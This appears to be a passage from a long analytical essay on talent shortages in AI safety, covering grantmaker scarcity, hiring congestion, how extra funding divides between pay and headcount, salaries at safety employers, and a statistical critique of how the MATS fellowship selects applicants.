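According to Hazell, managers' time limits the number of junior staff. He says this matters more in grantmaking than in research, where a manager can review a paper before anyone relies on it. A busy manager will find it harder to spot a bad judgement about a grant, so funders are slow to give new staff authority over money. He also thinks Coefficient Giving has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

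The shortage of grantmakers is therefore largely a shortage of experienced people, like the shortage of research leads, but it is smaller. The field would need dozens more grantmakers rather than thousands, and if Muehlhauser is right, each could put dozens or hundreds of other people to work. Funders could also do more to train grantmakers, since 80,000 Hours says the job has no well-developed training route. One reader proposed giving promising applicants a small budget first and a larger one if they chose well. The funder would then learn about a candidate's judgement from real grants while risking a few thousand dollars.

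### Hundreds of applicants and no hire

Employers outside grantmaking report the same pattern. In mid-2026, a recruiter who matches experienced operations staff with AI safety groups looked into 27 searches for senior people. Many of the searches had attracted several hundred applicants, but only seven had ended in a hire over the previous six months. About half of those seven had never been open to the public.

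Employers rely on personal networks partly because of congestion: they receive more applications than they can properly consider. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post. Spending five minutes on each would take 56 hours, and some recruiters reportedly spend 30 seconds. AI tools have also made written applications easy to produce and hard to trust. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, though written after a frustrating job search, is sympathetic to employers. It argues that anyone hiring should exhaust their professional network before going to the expense of an open round.

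Teichman's interviewees said that employers learn things from a personal endorsement that they don't learn from a CV. Relying on endorsements makes it easier to match people whom somebody in the field already knows, but harder to match everyone else, because they never hear about posts filled through friends. Several people in AI safety told one person with more than 20 years in public health that former government employees were too rigid for the work. They were judging an individual by a stereotype, and an introduction from a trusted colleague might have changed their minds.

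The empty posts are harder to interpret. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes employers who want operations leaders with long experience and a commitment to the cause, but who mostly find junior people who are committed or senior people who aren't. If so, the people they want are rare, and better matching won't produce them. The recruiter believed this at first, but changed their mind after talking to about 100 people, some 40 of whom had more than ten years' experience. Many had taken several courses on AI safety and understood the risks well, yet employers had turned them down.

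These were people who had sought out help, so they may be unusually keen. The recruiter was also judging them by conversation, which can make candidates seem better than they are. In earlier interviews, one employer said that operations candidates who had seemed impressive did surprisingly badly in work trials. Both accounts could be true if, as the recruiter suggested, many of the people running these searches had never done a senior operations job and so didn't know what to look for. They might reject a good candidate for not using the field's jargon and advance a weak one who did. In that case, good candidates exist, but too few people can recognise them.

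Sometimes a role stays unfilled because the organisation isn't ready to hire, and neither more applicants nor people better at judging them would help. For example, a founder who wants an experienced head of operations but won't let anyone else make decisions may turn down one candidate after another for poor "fit".

### What happens to the runners-up

An employer learns most about the few candidates who reach the end of a hiring round. One senior professional went through eight stages, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews and a work trial, over eight months for a job managing a small team. When such a candidate narrowly misses out, the next employer usually starts again from the CV.

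Suppose 500 people apply for a job and 10 of them could do it well. The employer picks five finalists, three of whom are among the 10, and hires one of the three. Of the four remaining finalists, two could do a similar job elsewhere. Another employer who knew the names of those four finalists could pick one at random and have an even chance of getting a good candidate, compared with a one in 50 chance when picking from the original 500 applicants.

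The first employer has little reason to pass the names on, because it paid for the tests and another organisation would get the benefit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many application forms already let candidates agree to have their details shared, and that employers could make more use of this. Some employers pass people on informally, as Kidd did with the mentors MATS had no room for.

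A man who runs an AI safety community in Sydney objected that many rejected finalists did not come close to being hired. An employer that rejects a competent candidate as a poor fit for the field's culture won't want to recommend them to anyone else. He also thought it a bad sign when a candidate failed some applications at the first stage and others at the last, because employers had rejected them after both quick and careful reviews. The same record could equally mean that the early stages are close to random.

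Seeing how runners-up do when a second employer considers them would tell these readings apart. If poor fit were the usual reason for rejecting them, other AI safety groups would mostly reject them too. By late summer 2026, the recruiter had made about 60 referrals, all within the previous two weeks. A few of the people the recruiter was helping had since received offers or come close, at employers that included Coefficient Giving and BlueDot. These results are too few and too early to show how much talent the field is losing, and nobody has published a larger count of where runners-up end up.

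## Whether more money brings more researchers or only higher pay

An economist would advise an employer whose senior post has been open for a year to offer more money, because in most markets pay rises until employers can hire as many people as they want at the going rate. By that reasoning, a lasting "talent shortage" only means that employers are offering good people less than they could earn elsewhere. A higher offer may well fill the post, but if the new hire comes from another safety group, the field has the same researchers as before and pays more for them.

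### How a bigger pay budget divides

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work in a field rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the pay budget grows by a factor G, then

growth in pay = G^(1/(1+ε))

growth in researchers = G^(ε/(1+ε))

The two multiply to G, because the budget is pay times the number of people.

Suppose a field employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and donors raise the pay budget by 50 per cent, from $20 million to $30 million.

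| Elasticity | Researchers | Pay | New money that goes on raises for the first 100 | New money per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $300,000 | $10.0m | no extra researchers |
| 0.5 | 114 | $262,000 | $6.2m | $691,000 |
| 2 | 131 | $229,000 | $2.9m | $322,000 |
| Unlimited | 150 | $200,000 | none | $200,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the field gets 14 per cent more researchers and 31 per cent higher pay. With an elasticity of 2, it gets 31 per cent more researchers and 14 per cent higher pay. At 0.5, each extra researcher earns $262,000 but costs employers $691,000, because attracting new researchers means raising everyone else's pay too.

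The effect of pay on the supply of researchers surely differs between levels of the AI safety workforce. Fellowships turn away most applicants, so they could probably fill more places without raising their stipends. If stipends and computing were its only costs, MATS could fund 29 per cent more fellows on the same budget by halving its stipend, but this would favour people with savings, and some of the best applicants might choose Anthropic's programme instead. The number of people who can lead a team probably responds much less to pay, at least at first.

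### What happened when governments spent more on science

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared American government research spending with scientists' wages in a large household survey. Wages rose significantly with spending, most for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others whose work was close to defence. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on the findings, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This makes a general boom in technical pay a less likely explanation for the result.

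According to the paper, "a significant fraction" of the extra spending went into wages, and the usual estimates of what the spending achieved may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a programme credited with 100 units of extra research really produced 67 to 77. People sometimes cite the paper as proof that research money simply goes to higher pay for scientists, but these figures imply that the government still got most of the research it expected.

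Computer makers without federal money also had to pay electrical engineers higher wages, and Goolsbee concludes that government funding directly crowded out private research. A small AI safety nonprofit is in the same position when a large grant lets another group raise its salaries.

Sudden growth in funding brings its own problems. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2008) report in *Be Careful What You Wish For* that scientists responded by submitting more proposals, and the NIH continued to fund about a quarter of them. Laboratories took on many more postdocs (researchers with a doctorate and a temporary contract), especially from abroad.

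After the doubling, the government froze the NIH's budget. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20 per cent, but submissions kept growing because scientists who feared for their laboratories applied repeatedly. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. Success rates therefore fell only once the budget stopped growing, and much of the harm fell on young researchers who had trained while money was plentiful.

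The money's effect on research is less clear. American laboratories published steadily more biomedical papers, but the growth did not speed up much. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that it is hard to tell whether a slower increase would have produced more research, but they favour one because expanding twice as fast costs more than twice as much. Lerchenmueller (2018) found in a working paper, *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, that the influx of NIH money led scientists to publish 14 per cent fewer papers. He argued that it may have pushed them towards safer, more average projects, though paper counts are a crude measure of that.

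Philanthropic funding for AI safety roughly tripled in a single year, much faster than NIH funding ever grew. If it now levels off, the fellows of 2026 could find, as postdocs did in 2003, that they have trained for a field that has stopped adding jobs.

### The price of a new research topic

Funders can also try to attract established scientists from neighbouring subjects. The economist Kyle Myers studied NIH competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. He describes two analyses in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019).

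One study compares scientists with equally good proposals but different chances of winning funding because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The other estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change their research, based on which competitions they enter. Myers knew how much money each competition offered and how closely each scientist's earlier work resembled its topic. If scientists far from a topic enter only when the sum is large, one can infer how much they need to move. To change their research by 30 per cent, which was common in the data, scientists would have to expect about $4 million. None of the NIH's common grants is that large. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018),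 estimated that a "qualitatively small" change would take four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

Scientists' similarity to a topic affected whether they applied far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

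The $4 million is money for research, not salary, and a medical laboratory with specialised equipment and staff is harder to redirect than someone who trains neural networks. Many machine learning researchers may need to change little about their work to move into interpretability or evaluations. Even so, Myers's results suggest that Britain's Alignment Project, whose grants were far smaller, mainly attracted people whose work was already close to alignment, or who could describe it that way.

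Targeted funding may still be well spent. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that more productive scientists apply for targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of steering scientists.

### What AI safety employers pay

In March 2026, Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertised a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, plus shares. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company was offering senior software engineers $320,000 to $405,000 that summer. Safety researchers at Anthropic don't seem to take a pay cut for doing safety work.

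METR, a nonprofit, promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. In late 2025 it advertised $250,000 to $450,000 for someone to lead a line of research (*Research Stream Lead*), and in 2026 it advertised a slightly higher range for researchers (*Member of Technical Staff*). Britain's AI Security Institute pays much less, even with an allowance for technical talent. The top package in its *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* advertisement is a civil service salary of £68,770 plus a £76,230 allowance.

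| Employer | Post | Advertised pay, without shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–500,000 |
| METR | Researcher | $286,000–503,000 |
| METR | Research lead | $250,000–450,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research scientist, top two levels | £125,000–145,000 |

The midpoint of Anthropic's range is only 8 per cent above the midpoint for METR's researchers, but METR probably pays near the top of the nonprofit range and has only recently done so. In an older advertisement, apparently from late 2023, METR offered $158,000 to $276,000. Both ends of its range have since risen by about 80 per cent. The British institute's top package is worth roughly $190,000, a little over half of Anthropic's lowest salary for alignment researchers.

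Stock awards make the pay gap much bigger. OpenAI's average $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). If that is a yearly figure, a safety researcher who received it on top of Anthropic's midpoint salary would get about $1.9 million a year, nearly five times METR's midpoint. The typical gap is probably smaller, because a few very large awards can raise the average.

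Nonprofits would struggle to match such offers for long. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that OpenAI expected to spend 46 per cent of a year's revenue on pay and benefits, compared with 15 per cent at Google in the year before it went public. OpenAI's investors accept this spending because they expect large profits later, whereas a charity's donors get no financial return.

Some of the money spent on higher pay returns to safety research as donations. Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of shares, and an employee who gave away $400,000 of shares a year could pay for a researcher at METR. But this would add a researcher to the field only if METR could find one who wasn't already working on safety.

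### Whether people who move still do safety work

The pay gap matters less when companies hire researchers away from nonprofits to continue the same work, as they sometimes do. Anthropic's alignment team studies how to supervise models more capable than people and how to keep a model safe in adversarial situations, so a nonprofit researcher could join it without changing subject. But the team also assesses Claude before release and builds safeguards, which is more closely tied to the company's products.

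Joe Carlsmith, who had worked full time at Open Philanthropy since 2019, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character and guiding principles at Anthropic. Most people in the field would call that safety work. But someone who explains a move publicly and at length is unlikely to be typical, and nobody has published a count of what people who make such moves work on a few years later.

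Most jobs at AI companies have little to do with safety. Olson calls spending on safety roles "a rounding error" compared with what companies spend on making their systems more powerful. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising more than 500 jobs, including about 90 in sales and over 60 in AI research and engineering. A former safety fellow who takes a general research job there may end up making models more capable.

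A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to Anthropic and keeps the same subject can study the company's strongest models more closely than an outsider can, but can no longer judge them independently. The effect on the field also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. If Anthropic had another candidate who was almost as good, hiring the nonprofit's researcher adds little to its work and may leave the nonprofit without a leader.

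### The first year and the fifth

Training a senior researcher takes years, so higher pay produces almost no new ones within a few months. At first, a bigger budget mostly moves existing researchers between employers. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* described elite researchers who kept moving between AI companies that had offered them almost everything money could buy.

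Over a longer period, higher pay draws in people from machine learning and encourages junior researchers to stay. If the elasticity of supply for senior safety researchers were 0.1 in the first year and 2 after five years, a 50 per cent rise in the pay budget would first raise their pay by 45 per cent and their number by 4 per cent. A funder who judged the policy at that point would think it had failed. By the fifth year, their number would be 31 per cent above where it started, and pay would have fallen back to 14 per cent above.

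The fall in pay would disappoint people who chose the field when pay was at its peak. American engineering has gone through such cycles, in which high pay attracted students who graduated years later into a more crowded market.

McAleese's count of technical AI safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, and METR's advertised pay rose by about 80 per cent over a partly overlapping period. Taken at face value, those figures imply an elasticity of about 1.2, but this estimate is rough and not very reliable. It is biased upwards because many people joined as AI advanced quickly, whatever the pay. METR has also probably raised pay more than most employers, which would bias the estimate downwards.

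### Why employers don't simply raise pay

Some nonprofits hold salaries down because a high offer to one person leads others to expect the same. If a group pays ten researchers $200,000 each and has to raise them all to $300,000 to hire an excellent candidate at that salary, the hire costs $1.3 million a year. The group may leave the post empty even if the candidate's work would be worth $1 million. Some donors also dislike charities paying such salaries. METR's advertisements suggest that a nonprofit can overcome both problems if its funders are willing.

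Employers also want people who share their aims, and higher pay makes such people harder to identify. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote online that they had answered honestly and said they would not be happy. Others may say what they think the company wants to hear, especially since some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, according to Fore. Requiring shared aims shrinks the pool of candidates, which pushes pay up, although committed people may accept less than they could earn elsewhere.

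Short grants make a given salary less attractive. Suppose a researcher has a one-year grant with a 70 per cent chance of renewal, and would need six months to find other work if it were not renewed. On average, the researcher would spend 0.15 years without pay for each year of paid work. The grant must therefore pay 15 per cent more than a permanent job to leave the researcher equally well off, and even more if the researcher dislikes risk. A three-year grant at a lower salary could attract the same person.

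Funders that don't know their future budgets can't easily promise longer support. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested that the NIH add a sum to each research grant, which universities would save and use to keep researchers employed when funding levelled off. AI safety funders could try this while money is plentiful. It would most help the independent researchers and small groups who now depend on one grant after another.

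## How well applications pick out good researchers

Higher pay and longer grants attract more candidates, but the field gains good researchers only if programmes and employers choose well. Fellowships judge applicants mainly by written applications and tests, and reject almost all of them. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Pivotal Research accepts about 3 per cent and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent.

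Applicants to MATS have multiplied much faster than places. MATS took 31 fellows in 2022, which implies about 94 applicants. In summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants for about 120 places, or 23 times as many applicants for four times as many places. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications fell from 1,184 to 878 between two cohorts along the way, then rose again.

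It is unclear whether the acceptance rate is still falling. The 2025 rate was 4.3 per cent of everyone who sent in the first form, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. The summer 2026 rate, 5.7 per cent, lies between the two.

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships had a success rate of 9.6 per cent in their latest round, which Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026) cited as a sign of fierce competition. MATS looks harder to get into, but the comparison is loose because the European fellowships require a doctorate, while anyone over 18 can apply to MATS.

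Low acceptance rates also don't show how many people fail to get a place anywhere. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programmes with 40 places each, every programme accepts 4 per cent, but up to 200 people get a place. A programme that takes 4 per cent of its applicants may not get the best 4 per cent of candidates either. Strong candidates tend to get an offer and stop applying, while weaker ones keep applying, so each new pool contains many people whom other programmes have already rejected.

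A programme can reject nearly all its applicants and still have unfilled places. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* shows that the programme planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026 and made 126 offers, but only 108 people had accepted at the time of the analysis in May. Another 63 were on the waiting list. MATS may have filled the remaining places before the programme began in June, or found that the people waiting did not suit the mentors who had space.

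### The MATS round of summer 2026

That analysis of fellow selection at MATS (2026) is the most detailed evidence on how well applications work in AI safety. It uses the programme's internal records for five cohorts. It is unsigned and is not on MATS's main website, and MATS does not appear to have commented on it publicly. The technical notes refer to an AI coding agent's instruction file, so an AI system probably did much of the work. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the figures below come from the tables.

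Each stream mostly reviewed its own applicants until summer 2026, the first round with central review. Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum, and a language model then scored the rest against written criteria. Those who scored well enough applied to particular streams, whose mentors could interview them or set work tests before ranking the people they wanted.

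MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% | 40% |
| Got an interview, work test or other follow-up | 519 | 24% | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% | 36% |
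| Received an offer | 126 | 6% | 67% |

More than half of all applicants left at the second stage, before any mentor had considered them. Mentors then passed over 615 of the 804 applicants who reached them. Another part of the analysis gives the number who reached mentors as 1,059, with no explanation for the difference. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had applied to the empirical track, which was by far the largest.

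For that track, MATS combined the language model's marks into a composite score between 0 and 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical mark came from machine learning engineering, 30 per cent from software engineering and 20 per cent from mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was more distant.

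An applicant who scores 4 for research, 2 for machine learning, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills gets a technical mark of 2.7. Their composite score is 3.4 if the language model judges their experience directly relevant, but 2.6 if it judges the same experience distant. The average among empirical applicants who reached mentors was about 2.5, so this one judgement could make an outstanding applicant look ordinary.

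### What the score predicted

One way to test such a score is to measure its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked scored higher than a randomly chosen one whom they didn't. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 empirical applicants. That figure overstates how well the score predicts rankings, because MATS had used the score to decide which applicants mentors would see, and mentors could not rank people they never saw. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached mentors, the AUC was 0.68, which means the score put the wrong person first in about one of every three pairs.

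Splitting the applicants into fifths by score shows the same thing:

| Fifth, by score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked | Ranked, as a share of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The text beside these results gives applicants in the top tenth a 60 to 70 per cent chance of being ranked. That can't be right, because it would mean at least 100 ranked people in the top tenth, and there were only 97 in the top fifth.

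Mentors were five times as likely to want someone from the top fifth by score as someone from the bottom fifth. But they passed over seven in ten of the top scorers, and 22 of the 147 people they ranked came from the lower three-fifths. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* found that weighting the five component marks equally predicted mentors' choices just as well as the formula's weights did.

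The composite score did worse at predicting results on a test that MATS had not designed. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the streams and gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering task. For the 87 people who completed it, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no correlation (0.05) between the composite score and the task result. But all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which alone makes a low correlation likely.

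### From application to performance

Mentors can choose badly too, so a score's agreement with their choices is only limited evidence that it picks out good researchers. Predicting how well fellows do once they arrive would be more useful. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings when the analysis appeared, but mentors had rated fellows in the three previous cohorts on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

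MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used test results, education and reviewers' marks to predict the average of the mentors' ratings. It measured success by R², the share of the variation in ratings that the application accounts for. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looked separately at CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that applicants had to take.

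| Cohort | Fellows | R² for the whole application | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

The number of fellows applies to the R² column; the coding results come from slightly different samples. According to the accompanying text, applications explain less than 25 per cent of the variation, but the figure is higher for two of the three cohorts in the source's table. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* gives 37 and 58 for the first two cohorts.

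With so few fellows, the R² figures are too high. A model with many features and few people will seem to explain something even if the features are random numbers. On average it will show an R² of

p / (n − 1)

for p features and n people. The model seems to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others, so random numbers would have produced about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17. The 0.08 for winter 2024–25 is therefore no sign of prediction at all. The standard correction brings the other two down to about 0.24 and 0.12.

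Human reviewers may have assessed applications better than software did. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four marks from human reviewers accounted for 16 and 18 per cent of the variation in two cohorts' ratings, while an AI model's counts of each applicant's skills accounted for 5 and 6 per cent. MATS's full automated review in 2026 was more sophisticated than these counts, but nobody has yet tested it on the older cohorts.

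The coding test seems worst at picking out good researchers. Applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, but their mentors rated them no higher than other participants. The anonymous analyst called this finding robust and recommended that MATS drop the test or rely on it less.

### Why the fellows who got in are a misleading sample

Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so nobody knows how the other 95 per cent of applicants would have done. This is a problem for the recommendation above and for every figure in the last table.

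Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose an application score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance across all 2,203 applicants, and so explains 25 per cent of the variation. If MATS admits the 126 highest scorers, their scores will all be very similar, and the small differences left between them will say little about who does best. With a correlation of r in the full pool, the correlation among those admitted is

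r · s / √(1 − r² + r² · s²)

where s is the spread of scores among the admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. Here s is about 0.38 and the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The same score, with exactly the same merit, now explains about 5 per cent of the variation instead of 25.

MATS never admitted people strictly by one score, so the true distortion is probably smaller than this. But selecting on several qualities at once creates another distortion. A mentor who takes someone with a poor coding score usually has another reason, such as an impressive paper. Fellows who code badly will therefore tend to be unusually good at something else, and may earn the same ratings as strong coders even though coding ability helps. A correlation near zero among fellows could therefore come from a useful test as well as a useless one.

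MATS has kept some coding in its application process. Applicants to the empirical track for January 2027 who get far enough take a three-to-five-hour assessment. Keeping it is defensible on this evidence, but that is a lot of time to ask of applicants for a test whose value nobody has shown.

Mentors' ratings are an unreliable measure of research ability. Mentors gave four separate marks, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in them. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that mentors' ratings barely agreed with other reviewers' scores for the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme, with correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellow correlated at only 0.5, even a perfect measure of ability could explain no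 more than half of the variation in one mentor's ratings.

People in the field also disagree about what makes a good fellow, so an application process could be excellent by one standard and poor by another. In a public exchange in 2025, a critic argued that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, because many recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. A MATS director replied that fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, and that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run experiments and would learn strategy later.

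The small samples inflate the raw R² figures, while noisy ratings and the omission of everyone MATS rejected lower them. For the whole selection process, including interviews and work tests, a correlation with later performance of anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 seems plausible.

### What applicants spend

MATS (2026) told prospective summer applicants that most people finished the first form in one to two hours. One applicant to an earlier round logged 22 hours in total: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to streams, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a work test. The applicant got full marks on the coding test but did not receive an offer.

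Most applicants drop out before the later steps, so multiplying 22 hours by 2,203 applicants would overstate the total. A fairer estimate for summer 2026 assumes that everyone spent as long as this applicant did on each step they reached, and that every empirical applicant who passed the first screen took the coding test.

| Step | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General form | 2,203 | 4 | 8,800 |
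| Coding test | 1,592 | 2 | 3,200 |
| Applications to streams | 804 | 13 | 10,500 |
| Work test | 519 | 3 | 1,600 |

The total comes to about 24,000 hours of applicants' time, or 190 hours for each offer. The 108 people who accepted would together work about 52,000 hours during the twelve-week programme, so applicants spent nearly half as much time applying as the fellows would spend on research. If we use MATS's own estimate of how long the first form takes, the total is closer to 18,000 hours. One person's log is weak evidence for these estimates, and a careful applicant may well spend longer than most.

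Applicants can reuse some of their work. The applicant advised others to polish their MATS answers because most fellowships ask similar questions, and found that Astra accepted the same references and coding score. Seven applications still took about 61 hours. They led to offers from Astra, SPAR and ERA, and the applicant believed ERA accepted about 1 per cent of its applicants. The SPAR offer came only after two mentors asked why the person they had interviewed was not on the list, which was due to a misunderstanding about how selection worked.

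This is one case, but it suggests that these programmes are not all measuring the same thing accurately. MATS may have had better candidates for its particular streams, or it may have made a mistake.

The demands of applying also affect who applies. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* points out that vague timetables favour candidates with plenty of free time, because others can't plan around them. A student between terms can fit in a work test at short notice more easily than an engineer with a full-time job and children. Pivotal Research cut its main form to less than an hour in 2026 after working out how much applying demanded of people. Shorter forms save applicants time, but they also make it easier for more people to apply.

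### Why everyone applies everywhere

Pivotal tells people that a 3 per cent chance is usually still worth taking. That is often true for the individual, since applying takes only a few hours and could lead to a change of career. But the advice does not account for the effect on other people, as every extra application takes up time that reviewers could have spent on the others.

*Managing congestion in matching markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models a market in which applying and screening both take effort. Applicants waste some of that effort on applications that nobody reads, and employers waste some on screening people who have already accepted another job.

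Suppose ten programmes have ten places each, and each can read 100 applications carefully. If 500 people apply to two programmes each, every programme receives 100 applications and reads them all. If one of those people instead applies to all ten, that person gets nearly ten careful readings for a little extra work, while everyone else gets about two.

Everyone else notices and does the same. Each programme now receives 500 applications and can read only 100 of them, so each applicant is back to an average of two careful readings. As before, 100 of the 500 applicants get places, but they have all done five times the work. An applicant who goes back to two applications while the others don't will do even worse, so nobody does.

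Economists would recognise this as a tragedy of the commons, like overfishing, with reviewers' attention as the shared resource. Arnosti and colleagues distinguish between markets where the main problem is applicants' wasted effort and markets where it is employers' screening costs. In the second kind, employers do badly and some stop taking part.

AI safety fellowships have elements of both. Places are scarce, so every programme gets a large number of applications. But the strongest candidates also get several offers, and the programmes they turn down have assessed them for nothing. Eighteen of MATS's 126 offers for summer 2026 had not been accepted by May. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* also states that there is "no cap" on how many streams people can apply to within the tracks they qualify for, so the same crowding can happen inside one programme.

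Overloaded reviewers can ignore some applications, skim all of them or, as MATS did, use a machine to reject most. MATS's central review probably saved mentors a great deal of reading, and it at least applied the same criteria to everyone. But crowding makes selection less accurate, which gives applicants another reason to apply to more places. Application limits, shared forms and signals of interest might break this cycle, though they would somewhat restrict applicants' freedom.

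### How many able people get turned away

The best clue comes from applicants whom MATS sent to mentors despite composite scores that were too low to advance them. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked 5 of the 14 people who advanced because of excellent coding scores (36 per cent), and 13 of the 118 who advanced because a language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream (11 per cent). Mentors ranked 19 per cent of all the empirical-track applicants who reached them.

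The analyst compared the 14 strong coders with the 14 lowest scorers among those who had advanced normally. Mentors ranked none of these low scorers. Their composite scores averaged 0.06, while those of the people MATS rejected averaged 1.78, so they can't have advanced because of their scores, and the comparison is almost worthless.

A third group had already trained with a mentor who runs a separate selection process. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed the central review and eight of the fourteen who failed it. Passing therefore made no visible difference to whether streams ranked these applicants, whose work a mentor had seen first-hand. But many of these rankings may have come from that same mentor.

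MATS rejected 892 empirical applicants without showing them to any mentor. If mentors had ranked them at the same rates as people with similar scores who got through, they would have picked about 80 more. The true number is probably lower, because those who got through usually had something else in their favour, such as a recommendation for a particular stream. If the rejected applicants were only a quarter as likely to be picked, the number would be 20. Another 63 people, whom mentors had wanted but MATS had not placed, were on the waiting list.

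That estimate takes mentors' judgement as correct. A simple model allows for mistakes at every stage. Suppose that applicants' ability and their overall showing in the selection process both follow bell curves, and that MATS makes offers to the 126 who show best. The result depends on the correlation between the two:

| Correlation | Of the 126 ablest applicants, how many get an offer | Rejected applicants who would do at least as well as the average fellow |
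|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | about 540 |
| 0.5 | 32 | about 290 |
| 0.7 | 51 | about 110 |

Choosing at random would find seven of the 126 most able applicants, so even the weakest process in the table does much better than chance. But the best one still misses most of the 126, because with 17 or 18 applicants for each offer, too many people are near the top for an imperfect test to tell apart.

On this model, MATS probably turned away between 100 and 500 people in summer 2026 who would have done as well as its average fellow. The range is wide because the correlation is a guess. The model also assumes bell curves. If a few applicants are far better than everyone else, and this is clear from their applications, MATS will admit more of the best applicants than the table suggests.

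Programmes say they have more good applicants than places. SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and those it accepts can be small. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob wrote that a three-day workshop for experienced professionals drew more than 700 applications and had to refuse some top candidates even after expanding. Rejection messages tend to be kind, so these remarks are weak evidence on their own. But according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, SPAR and Lateral Workshop also send separate letters to the applicants who came closest, which suggests that the programmes know who those applicants are.

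Rejection by one programme doesn't always keep people out of the field. Someone whom MATS rejects may join Astra a month later, and some return to MATS in a later round. But able people who take a rejection as a sign that they lack talent may leave the field without telling anyone. Nobody knows which is more common. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no controlled study of whether the programmes help their participants achieve more.

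## Whether AI that does research makes people less scarce

Most of the people MATS turned away in 2026 had applied to run experiments on AI models. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do much of that work.

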